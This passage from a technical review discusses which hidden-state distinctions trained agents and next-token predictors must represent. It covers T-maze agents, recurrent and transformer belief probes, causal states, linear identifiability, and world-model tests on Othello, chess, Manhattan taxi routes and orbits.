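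Corollary 4 concerns *regimes*, hidden conditions that change which bets are best. Suppose the cue in the T-maze is truthful on some days and reversed on others, and the agent can learn early in the day which kind of day it is. The same cue then requires opposite turns on the two kinds of day, so a successful agent has to remember which kind it is. In general, an agent with low regret can't often represent histories from different regimes with the same memory state when the same test requires opposite, confident bets.

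Nayebi compares such memories to emotions, which also persist and influence many kinds of behaviour, and describes them in the abstract as "resembling functional primitives of emotion". Nayebi adds that the claim is about functional organisation and doesn't depend on any theory of emotion or subjective experience. But the comparison goes beyond the corollary, which requires only that two memory states differ when a bet depends on the regime. The difference doesn't have to affect attention or learning, influence unrelated tasks, or make anything good or bad for the agent. An ordinary T-maze meets the corollary's conditions if the two regimes are "reward up" and "reward down", and few people would call a memory of the cue an emotion. The corollary is good evidence that competent agents track hidden conditions, but it adds little to the case that they have anything like moods.

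### Beliefs inside recurrent networks

These theorems don't predict how much more than the minimum a trained agent will remember. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured this in recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step from the previous state and the latest input. They trained five kinds of network by Q-learning, with four training runs each, without giving them the belief. At intervals, they used a second neural network to estimate the *mutual information* between each network's internal state and the correct belief, meaning the number of bits that either one reveals about the other.

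In a T-maze of length 50, reward and information about the belief both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.53 at length 100, and 0.55 in a shorter maze where the agent moved in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. At length 50, no network with less than 5 bits of information earned the maximum reward, and the best had about 6.5 bits. The maze has 102 states (51 positions in each of two layouts), so a complete belief contains 6.67 bits.

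An optimal agent needs only one of those bits. Most of what the best networks stored must have been about their position in the corridor, which doesn't affect their choice of move. They probably stored it because Q-learning trains a network to estimate values, and values in the corridor depend on the distance to the reward. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating values generally takes a richer summary of the past than acting optimally does. Their 5-bit threshold therefore results from how these networks learned and isn't a requirement of the maze.

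The same pattern appeared in Mountain Hike, where an agent tries to reach a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude. The correlation between information and reward was 0.59, and 0.60 in a version where the agent didn't know which way it was facing at the start.

They also added variables that drifted at random and were irrelevant to the task, and gave the networks noisy readings of them. The networks' information about the relevant variables rose during training, while their information about the irrelevant ones fell. In the T-maze, both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. But with four irrelevant variables, the T-maze network still had more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The researchers didn't intervene on the internal states to find out whether the networks used what they stored.

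### More distinctions than necessary

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared entire memories instead of measuring information. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, each with a hidden quantity that changed from one episode to the next. In one gambling task, the agent gets 20 pulls on a slot machine with two levers and isn't told how likely each lever is to pay out. To play optimally, it is enough to remember the number of wins and losses on each lever.

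One study fed the same histories to a trained network and an optimal agent and recorded the memory states of both. It then trained a translator from one set of states to the other and checked whether the translated states were accurate and produced the right outputs. If translation works in both directions, the two agents draw the same distinctions.

The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal. Translation from the networks' states to the optimal agent's states worked well, but translation in the other direction sometimes failed. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks were distinguishing histories that the optimal agent merged. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same number of heads and tails, so an optimal predictor of a biased coin can treat them alike. A network may still remember the order, which its training did not penalise.

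In the gambling tasks, the network's states could often be translated into the optimal agent's memory about as well before training as after it. A large random network tends to map every history to a different internal state, so a flexible enough translator can recover almost anything about the history from that state. Successful translation is therefore weak evidence that training taught a network to track beliefs, unless the translator does worse on an untrained network.

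In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on harder tasks. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent can give up some reward to listen for the tiger before it chooses, but what it hears may be misleading. Some networks learned from reward alone. Others had a part that learned to predict the next observation and reward, and they chose their actions using that part's summary of the past.

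Both kinds of network came close to the best possible reward on the slot machines and the easier tiger tasks, but the summaries in the networks that learned to predict were closer to the optimal beliefs. So two agents can do a task equally well even when one's summary is much closer to the optimal belief than the other's. On the hardest tiger task, where the tiger moved and listening was less reliable, only the networks that learned to predict came close to the best possible reward.

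The tidier summaries may also have helped when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both kinds of network on a tiger task in which listening was right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them, without further training, at 80 per cent. The networks that had learned to predict scored −15.9 on average, and the others −25.6. An agent that has to handle both conditions may need distinctions that neither condition requires by itself, although the experiment doesn't show which distinctions helped.

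Li and colleagues penalised networks for storing information, which brings trained agents closer to storing the minimum. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changed how the robot arm moved but never which action the expert chose. The networks stored at most 0.04 bits about the mass while grasping the object, and succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of attempts. Networks also trained to identify the mass stored up to 8.7 bits about it.

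Even with the penalty, the networks sometimes kept information they no longer needed. In the task with two cues, successful networks kept 1.38 bits on average after the grasp, when 1 bit would have been enough. A stronger penalty reduced this to 1.26 bits, but the success rate fell from 97 to 70 per cent. Training networks to predict the expert's future actions helped them remember the cues over long waits, but it also led them to store about half a bit of information on the arm's starting position. Phasing out this extra training before the end removed nearly all of that information.

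### The part of a belief that decisions need

Uncertainty about the hidden state doesn't matter if one action is best in every state that is still possible. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that with two actions, an agent unavoidably loses something exactly when each action is strictly better in some of the possible states. If the gap in cost between the actions is Δ, the expected loss is

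½ ( E|Δ| − |E Δ| ).

In the maze with the 90 per cent cue, the gap is 1 in favour of the correct turn. The loss is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, which matches the cue's one-in-ten error rate.

They also work out how much of a belief an agent needs for a whole family of goals. Imagine a boat that can take one of two courses through unknown currents and has to end up as close as possible to some point g on a map. If Y is the point where a course ends, the expected squared distance from the goal is

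E|Y − g|² = E|Y|² − 2g · E[Y] + |g|².

The last term is the same for both courses, so it cancels in the comparison. Only three numbers remain: the difference in E|Y|² and the two coordinates of the difference in E[Y]. They determine the better course for every goal on the map, however many hidden variables describe the currents. The average end points alone aren't enough, because if two courses have the same average end point, the one with more scattered end points is worse on average.

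Meng and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind needs at least three numbers to give the exact difference in cost. Fewer are enough to identify the better course, since doubling all three leaves the better course the same for every goal. The boat has to remember only the line on the map that separates the goals where one course is better from those where the other is, and which course goes with which side. Two histories can agree on both and still lead to very different beliefs about the currents, and an agent that merges them will choose equally well.

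## Next-token predictors: distinctions forced by prediction

An agent that acts can merge two histories whenever the same choices are best after both. A predictor has less freedom, because it has to give probabilities. Language models first learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty during this training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. Prediction therefore has no ties like the one in the three-cell room, where the middle cell could join either end.

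### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories h and h′ in the same *causal state* when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

A causal state is a predictive state for a process that no agent acts on. A predictor that stores only the causal state predicts as well as one that stores the whole history, so the causal state is a *sufficient statistic*.

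Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any summary that predicts as well as the causal states must refine them. If a summary gave histories from two causal states the same label, its forecast for that label would mix two different distributions. The mixture would be more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the summary would predict worse. The causal states therefore need the least memory, measured by entropy, of all summaries that predict equally well. Any such summary that needs no more memory must be the same partition with different labels, except perhaps on histories with zero probability.

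So every perfect predictor of the whole future must draw these distinctions, even if it is a lookup table. But Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a system that predicts only a limited stretch of the future can merge causal states whose predictions differ only beyond that stretch. A next-token predictor's output covers only one token.

### Same odds, different futures

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small process that produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats. A reader who joins at an unknown point starts by giving each of the three phases a probability of one third.

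Suppose the first token is 1. The fixed-1 phase always produces a 1, the coin phase does so half the time, and the fixed-0 phase never does. The token therefore came from the fixed-1 phase with probability 2/3 and from the coin phase with probability 1/3. The coin toss is next in the first case, and the fixed 0 is next in the second. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin toss is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
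|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The process has only three phases, but a predictor that starts without knowing the phase can pass through seven beliefs, each of which predicts a different future. Every longer history leads to one of the last three beliefs.

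After 10 and after 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose it is 0 in both cases. The history 100 must continue with a 1, because its second 0 can only be the fixed one. The history 010 must continue with a 0, because its last token was the coin toss. So 10 and 01 give the same odds for the next token, but can require different predictions for the token after that.

### Carrying information forward or looking back

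As with the cue in the T-maze, if a recurrent network were in the same state after 10 and 01, it would also be in the same state after 100 and 010, and at least one of its next predictions would be wrong. Shalizi and Shalizi (2004) state the general result in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*. If a summary is sufficient for the next step and can be updated from itself and the next token, it is sufficient for the whole future. A recurrent network that always predicts the next token perfectly must therefore distinguish all the causal states.

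A *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this list and can bring in information from earlier positions through a mechanism called *attention*. Suppose a text begins with a 0 or a 1, continues with eight coin tosses, and then repeats its first token. A recurrent network has to carry the first token through all the coin tosses, whereas a transformer can fetch it when predicting the tenth token, so the positions in between need not hold it.

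A belief state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the whole future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some processes, a next-token predictor can be correct even if the numbers from which it computes its output do not form a belief state. The same is true of models that predict a fixed number of tokens at once.

Designers can add the missing requirement. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer so that a small extra network can predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. The state then has to be updatable like a recurrent network's, so the argument about 10 and 01 applies again. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts this method because a transformer that can look back at its whole history has no inherent pressure to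 compress it into one summary.

### The shape of beliefs inside a transformer

Whether ordinary transformers form belief states anyway is an empirical question. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, on data from two artificial processes. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state are points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. These points form a fractal.

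For every possible input, the researchers recorded the residual stream and calculated the correct belief b. They then fitted a linear probe,

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the recorded activity. In the last layer, the probe recovered the fractal closely. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it was not already there in the untrained network. A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs did about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe put every input near the centre of the triangle.

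In Mess3, however, each belief gives different next-token probabilities, so any network that predicts these probabilities correctly must have enough information in its last layer to determine the belief. The experiment also shows that a linear probe can recover the belief accurately. Good prediction did not guarantee this, because the output stage uses the logarithms of the token probabilities, while the belief is a linear function of the probabilities themselves.

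The second process, RRXOR, is a better test of whether transformers look beyond the next token. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token odds. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could with a probe that read all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token odds (R² = 0.31), so the network did distinguish histories that had the same odds.

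This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence from Mess3, because a probe that reads all the layers has several times as many inputs and the researchers ran the shuffling and hold-out tests only on Mess3. In both processes, though, the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. The researchers did not intervene on the beliefs, so they did not show that the network uses them.

Shai and colleagues suggest that, to predict as well as possible, a transformer must hold everything relevant to the future somewhere in its layers at each position. They acknowledge that this does not follow straightforwardly from the theorem for recurrent networks, and the text that repeats its first token is a counterexample. Optimal prediction doesn't force a transformer to represent the beliefs linearly either. They cite one whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly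 without doing so.

### Why a network might prepare for later tokens

Training can still lead a transformer to compute features before it needs them. Later positions read from earlier ones, so an error at a later position also changes what the network learns to compute at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *pre-caching*. Their alternative explanation, *breadcrumbs*, is that the features most useful for the next token may also be useful for later tokens.

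To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models in which errors on later tokens could not influence the computations learned for earlier ones. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task. Their results on ordinary language fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching increased with model size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about Google's language model Gemma 2. Linear probes that predicted tokens further ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the immediate prediction. A language model may therefore hold information about later tokens mainly because that information helps it predict the next one.

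### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, with each step depending on the last. Attention adds up contributions from many positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 copes with this. They found that attention approximates the sum

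P(S) + Σ [ P(S | one earlier token) − P(S) ],

where S is the current hidden state. The network starts from the belief it would have without any text and adds a separate correction for each token.

Adding up the tokens' separate effects does not give the correct update. Suppose the hidden state never changed, and each of three tokens alone would raise the probability of one state from 1/3 to 0.6. The sum gives 1/3 + 3 × 0.27, or 1.13, which is too large to be a probability, while Bayes' rule gives 0.93. So probes after the attention step find a different fractal from the correct one. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then bends it into approximately the right shape.

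The theory also predicts how much attention each token gets. If the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a token's influence on the current belief is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. For x = 0.15, the influence falls to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 of its original size after one, two and three steps. The network's attention followed this pattern closely.

When x is more than 1/3, the factor is negative, so a token that counts for a state at one step counts against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with one attention mechanism, or *head*, per layer learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse. With two heads, it used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones, and recovered the full pattern. The process determined the final beliefs, but the intermediate fractal and the need for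 a second head came from the architecture. The theory matched the network well for moderately informative tokens and less closely for others.

### Beliefs in separate parts

Two networks can also store the same beliefs in different shapes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. The tokens did not mark the five parts. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state, so a belief about every combination of states would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only 5 × 2 = 10.

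When the parts are independent given the tokens, the ten numbers determine the joint format's 242, so either format allows perfect prediction. The trained transformer used the smaller format. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activity, whereas the joint format would have needed 135. The beliefs about different parts lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger transformers with 480 numbers in the residual stream, more than enough for the joint format, gave similar results.

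The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A reader can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and keeping five separate beliefs loses information that would help prediction. The networks still used about ten dimensions at a stage in the first few hundred training steps. With heavy noise they later used more dimensions and predicted better, while with light noise they stayed near ten. Some recurrent networks also favoured the separate format, though larger ones did so less clearly.

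In these processes, as in Mess3, each part's belief corresponds to its own next-token odds. The experiment therefore tests how networks represent beliefs, not whether they keep distinctions that predicting the next token does not require. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that respond to each other. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they remain so, and transformers trained on the agents' joint behaviour develop separate linear representations of these beliefs.

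### What identical predictions fix

A different set of theorems starts from the output and works backwards. In most language models, the last step computes the probability of token y after text x as

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Here f(x) is the list of M numbers in the last layer, and g(y) is a list of M numbers that the model has learned for token y. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens a and b and taking the logarithm leaves

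log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(a) − g(b) ).

Suppose two models always give the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation connecting the models' last layers. With M + 1 tokens there are M such equations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if the differences between the tokens' lists point in M independent directions in both models, the equations have a single solution,

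f′(x) = A f(x),

with the same invertible matrix A for every text. They call this requirement the *diversity condition*. It is easy to meet in a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in its last layer.

Under this condition, a linear probe that works on the last layer of one model has an exact counterpart in the other, whatever their training or inner workings. The theorem does not fix the angles between directions, because an invertible matrix can map perpendicular directions to ones that are not perpendicular. The directions for the five processes are perpendicular in those networks, but this does not follow from the theorem.

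The equations also imply that f(x) depends only on the next-token odds, so two texts with the same odds must have the same last-layer numbers. A model that meets the condition can therefore keep the difference between histories such as 10 and 01 only in earlier layers. The RRXOR network could have kept such differences in its last layer, because with only two tokens the odds fix one direction out of 64, but it still lost the geometry of the beliefs by that layer.

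*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' last layers to differ in size. Identical predictions then fix only the part of f(x) that affects the output, again up to a linear map. The rest can be distorted in any way. For example, a probe might read from a model's last layer whether the model would answer "yes" if asked whether a text is in English. If the probe uses only the part that affects the output, it has a counterpart in every model with the same predictions. But the step from "easy" to "easiest" can be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model and not in another, if the two steps differ in the part that doesn't affect the output.

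Real models never quite satisfy the assumption of identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that the formula gives every token a nonzero probability, so no such model can exactly match a language in which some sequences never occur.

### When predictions are only close

Predictions that are almost the same need not come from similar representations. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. One divides the remaining 0.001 between "dog" and "fox" in a ratio of 99 to 1, and the other in a ratio of 1 to 99. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is only about 0.005 because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. But the log-odds of "dog" against "fox" are 4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other, and these log-odds determine the geometry of the last layer.

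*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close to perfect prediction without their last layers being close to linear transformations of each other. The paper builds pairs of models whose last layers group the inputs in the same way but arrange the groups differently. Lengthening the token vectors g(y) makes both models more confident and reduces the divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The last layers don't change, and their average correlation is 0.001 or less even after the best linear matching.

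They saw a similar rearrangement in networks trained to classify small photographs, with only two numbers in the last layer. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation after linear matching was 0.55. The networks therefore performed about equally well with different representations, but their predictions also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, which is not small.

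Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on differences in log-probabilities across inputs and tokens. If two models are close enough by this measure, their last layers must be similar. The guarantee was too weak to apply to the photograph classifiers. But on simpler tasks, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar last layers.

The theorem about close predictions shows only what can happen. Roeder and colleagues found that trained models came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a version of identifiability that tolerates small errors and finds that some existing pretrained models satisfy it. A standard method for separating mixed signals could then determine the linear map except for the order and signs of the coordinates.

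## Board games: what networks encode about the position

The moves of a board game determine the position, so a network that sees only the moves could in principle work out the position. Researchers can calculate the true position after every move and check whether the network encodes it. They have done this most often with Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

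### What predicting legal moves forces

Suppose a predictor must determine which moves are legal after any sequence of moves. It has to distinguish two sequences if some continuation is legal after one but not the other; otherwise it may treat them as the same. Merging sequences wherever possible produces groups like causal states, but defined by legality instead of probability. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, the smallest machine that tracks the legal sequences has exactly one state for each group.

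Sequences that reach the same board with the same player to move always belong to the same group, so the predictor can discard the order of the moves. Sometimes it can discard part of the board too. When only one empty square remains, only the colours of the discs in line with it affect whether a player can move there.

Predicting legal moves at any single step forces even less, because many different boards have the same legal next moves. As in other prediction tasks, a recurrent network must still represent such boards differently if their legal moves can differ later in the game, but a transformer can look back at the earlier moves instead. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a transformer that plays legal Othello encodes the whole board at every move.

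### Reading the board and changing it

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

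They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent in every layer, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. For probes with a hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7 per cent in the trained network's seventh layer but stayed near 26 per cent on an untrained network.

A nonlinear probe can do some computing itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this one may have computed the board from information about the moves. An intervention gives better evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output was the same board with one disc flipped, and repeated this in each later layer. If the network used the encoded board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 2.7 errors per altered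 board without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes on the same network then classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75 per cent under the old labels. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe would score roughly 75 per cent by finding every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc.

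A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the colour, which is why a linear probe couldn't find it. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to its activity in each layer. This left 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

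The labels "mine" and "yours" carry the same information as "black" and "white" if you know whose turn it is, so a program that stored either pair could list the legal moves equally well. The task can force a network to distinguish positions, but it doesn't force the choice of labels. "Mine" and "yours" are probably convenient because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so a network has to learn it only once.

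Trained networks may still encode the board in the same format even when the task doesn't require it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and found that the board features they learned were very similar. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a linear encoding of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. These results suggest that the format is common among trained transformers, but they don't show that every competent predictor must use it.

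Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped and uses this to predict the next move, though the rules don't call for such a record. A program that updated the board one move at a time would need one, but an eight-layer transformer can't apply up to sixty updates in sequence, so the finding surprised them.

### A board built from rules of thumb

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so the network does not seem to always work out the board before the legal moves. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end, so the network may have simpler ways to find them. It still responded to changes in the board at that stage, which suggests that it uses more than one method.

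A 2024 blog post by Adam Karvonen and others described Othello-GPT as "a bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules instead of one general procedure. This is compatible with the probe results, because many local rules can together produce the right board nearly every time, and a probe that reads only the result doesn't show how the network computed it. The task doesn't force any particular procedure either. The network remains a standard test case, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses its internal activity to detect violations of the rules.

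*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains why such a network encodes squares that don't matter yet. Linear probes read the squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than those that don't, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But they still read the other squares better than chance.

The researchers traced this to different parts of the training signal. Errors on the next move pushed the network to encode relevant squares and had no detectable effect on its encoding of irrelevant ones. The encoding of irrelevant squares improved indirectly, partly through pre-caching for later moves but apparently more because the transformer uses the same weights at every point in the sequence. Once it has learned to track a square where that square matters, it runs the same computation where the square doesn't matter, so part of the encoded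 board is a by-product of the architecture.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which boards networks treat as alike when learning a new task. They labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, trained five kinds of network further on a few examples, and looked at the labels the networks gave to other games. All five tended to give the same label to different boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board instead, many of the incorrect boards the networks produced still had exactly the right legal moves.

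This is consistent with probes that are 99.6 per cent accurate, because the two methods measure different things. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 examples before they stopped improving, so they could find any linearly readable distinction. Further training on a small set shows which distinctions the network draws most readily, which are the ones its original task forces it to make at every step.

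### Why nearly perfect prediction is not enough

Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that if a predictor allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of any length. Such a predictor must distinguish between any two positions with different legal continuations, but one that is almost always right may not make any of these distinctions.

Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A predictor that always gives all seven columns the same probability, whatever the position, picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It encodes nothing about the board, but most tests of a single move would not reveal this.

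For the same reason, high average accuracy doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems about agents. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires competence at every goal. Nayebi's result about memory allows an average, but it implies little unless the tests often expose missing distinctions, and ordinary games contain few situations that expose them.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore designed tests for them. To test merging, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and generate 30 continuations after the first. The model fails if it gives any step of any continuation a probability below 1 per cent after the second sequence. To test separation, they take sequences that lead to different states and look at the continuations that are legal after only one of them. They then measure how many of these continuations the model gets right. Both tests compare outputs, so they don't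 penalise a model that encodes the same state in several ways but responds identically.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east".

| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Merges correctly | Separates correctly |
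|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys that were not in its training data. But the share of its routes that were valid fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The model trained on random walks handled detours much better.

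A low score on the merging test could come from small, scattered errors. If continuations last 40 turns and the chance of a mismatch is one in a thousand at each turn, a model fails about 70 per cent of the time. To check whether such errors explained the scores, the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the model trained on random walks implied streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to the real Manhattan. The model's errors were therefore not just random slips in following a correct map.

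### Othello and chess under attack

The two original versions of Othello-GPT also differ on these tests. The one trained on random games merged sequences correctly 98 per cent of the time and separated them almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on merging and 27 per cent on separating. Part of the zero may be legitimate, because earlier moves in a championship game give clues about the players and hence about their next moves, so a perfect predictor might have to separate sequences that reach the same board. But this network also failed at the rules. With a tenth of its moves replaced by other legal moves, it completed only 5 per cent of games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games.

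Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for failures in 24 transformers trained on chess games. Those with the most training data made legal predictions between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. The researchers then played against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. This forced an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games. That rose to 86 per cent when each game started with 60 random moves, which suggests the network had seemed reliable partly because its own good moves kept it in familiar positions.

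Probes often read the position correctly even when a chess network made a mistake. In another attack, Balogh and Jelasity chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. In the networks with the most training data, at least four fifths of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read. They also found that the changes that would improve the probe's reading were almost perpendicular to those that would improve the next move. They conclude that the probed board has little causal role in most of these networks.

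This conclusion is convincing for the last layer, the only one probed. By that point the network has done nearly all its computation, and two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Earlier layers could still use a representation of the board to choose moves. In Othello-GPT, the successful interventions changed several layers.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

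Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions from their past positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and the sun's masses, divided by the square of the distance between them.

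The predicted forces were poor. A search for the formula that best fitted them produced a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The original task doesn't require a network to represent everything that the force depends on. A light planet and a heavy one on the same orbit move almost identically, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a perfect forecaster could almost ignore their masses. It could also extend ellipses, as Kepler did before Newton, without representing forces at all. But this doesn't fully explain the failure, because three of the five formulas left out the distance from the sun, which follows directly from the positions in the input.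 The experiment is good evidence that a network can make excellent forecasts without Newton's law being easy for it to learn, but it doesn't show what information the network contained.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes the board position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked which human concepts the network had learned. They took concepts from the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish 8, added 116 of their own, and trained linear probes for them at many points during a million training steps.

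Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps. Stockfish's overall score for a position started becoming readable after 16,000 steps. The probes' accuracy in predicting it levelled off at 128,000, when a probe in the middle of the network could explain more than three-quarters of the score's variation. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, were readable in early layers but much less so in later ones. A few, mostly about pawns, never became readable, perhaps because the researchers limited how many of the network's values a probe could use.

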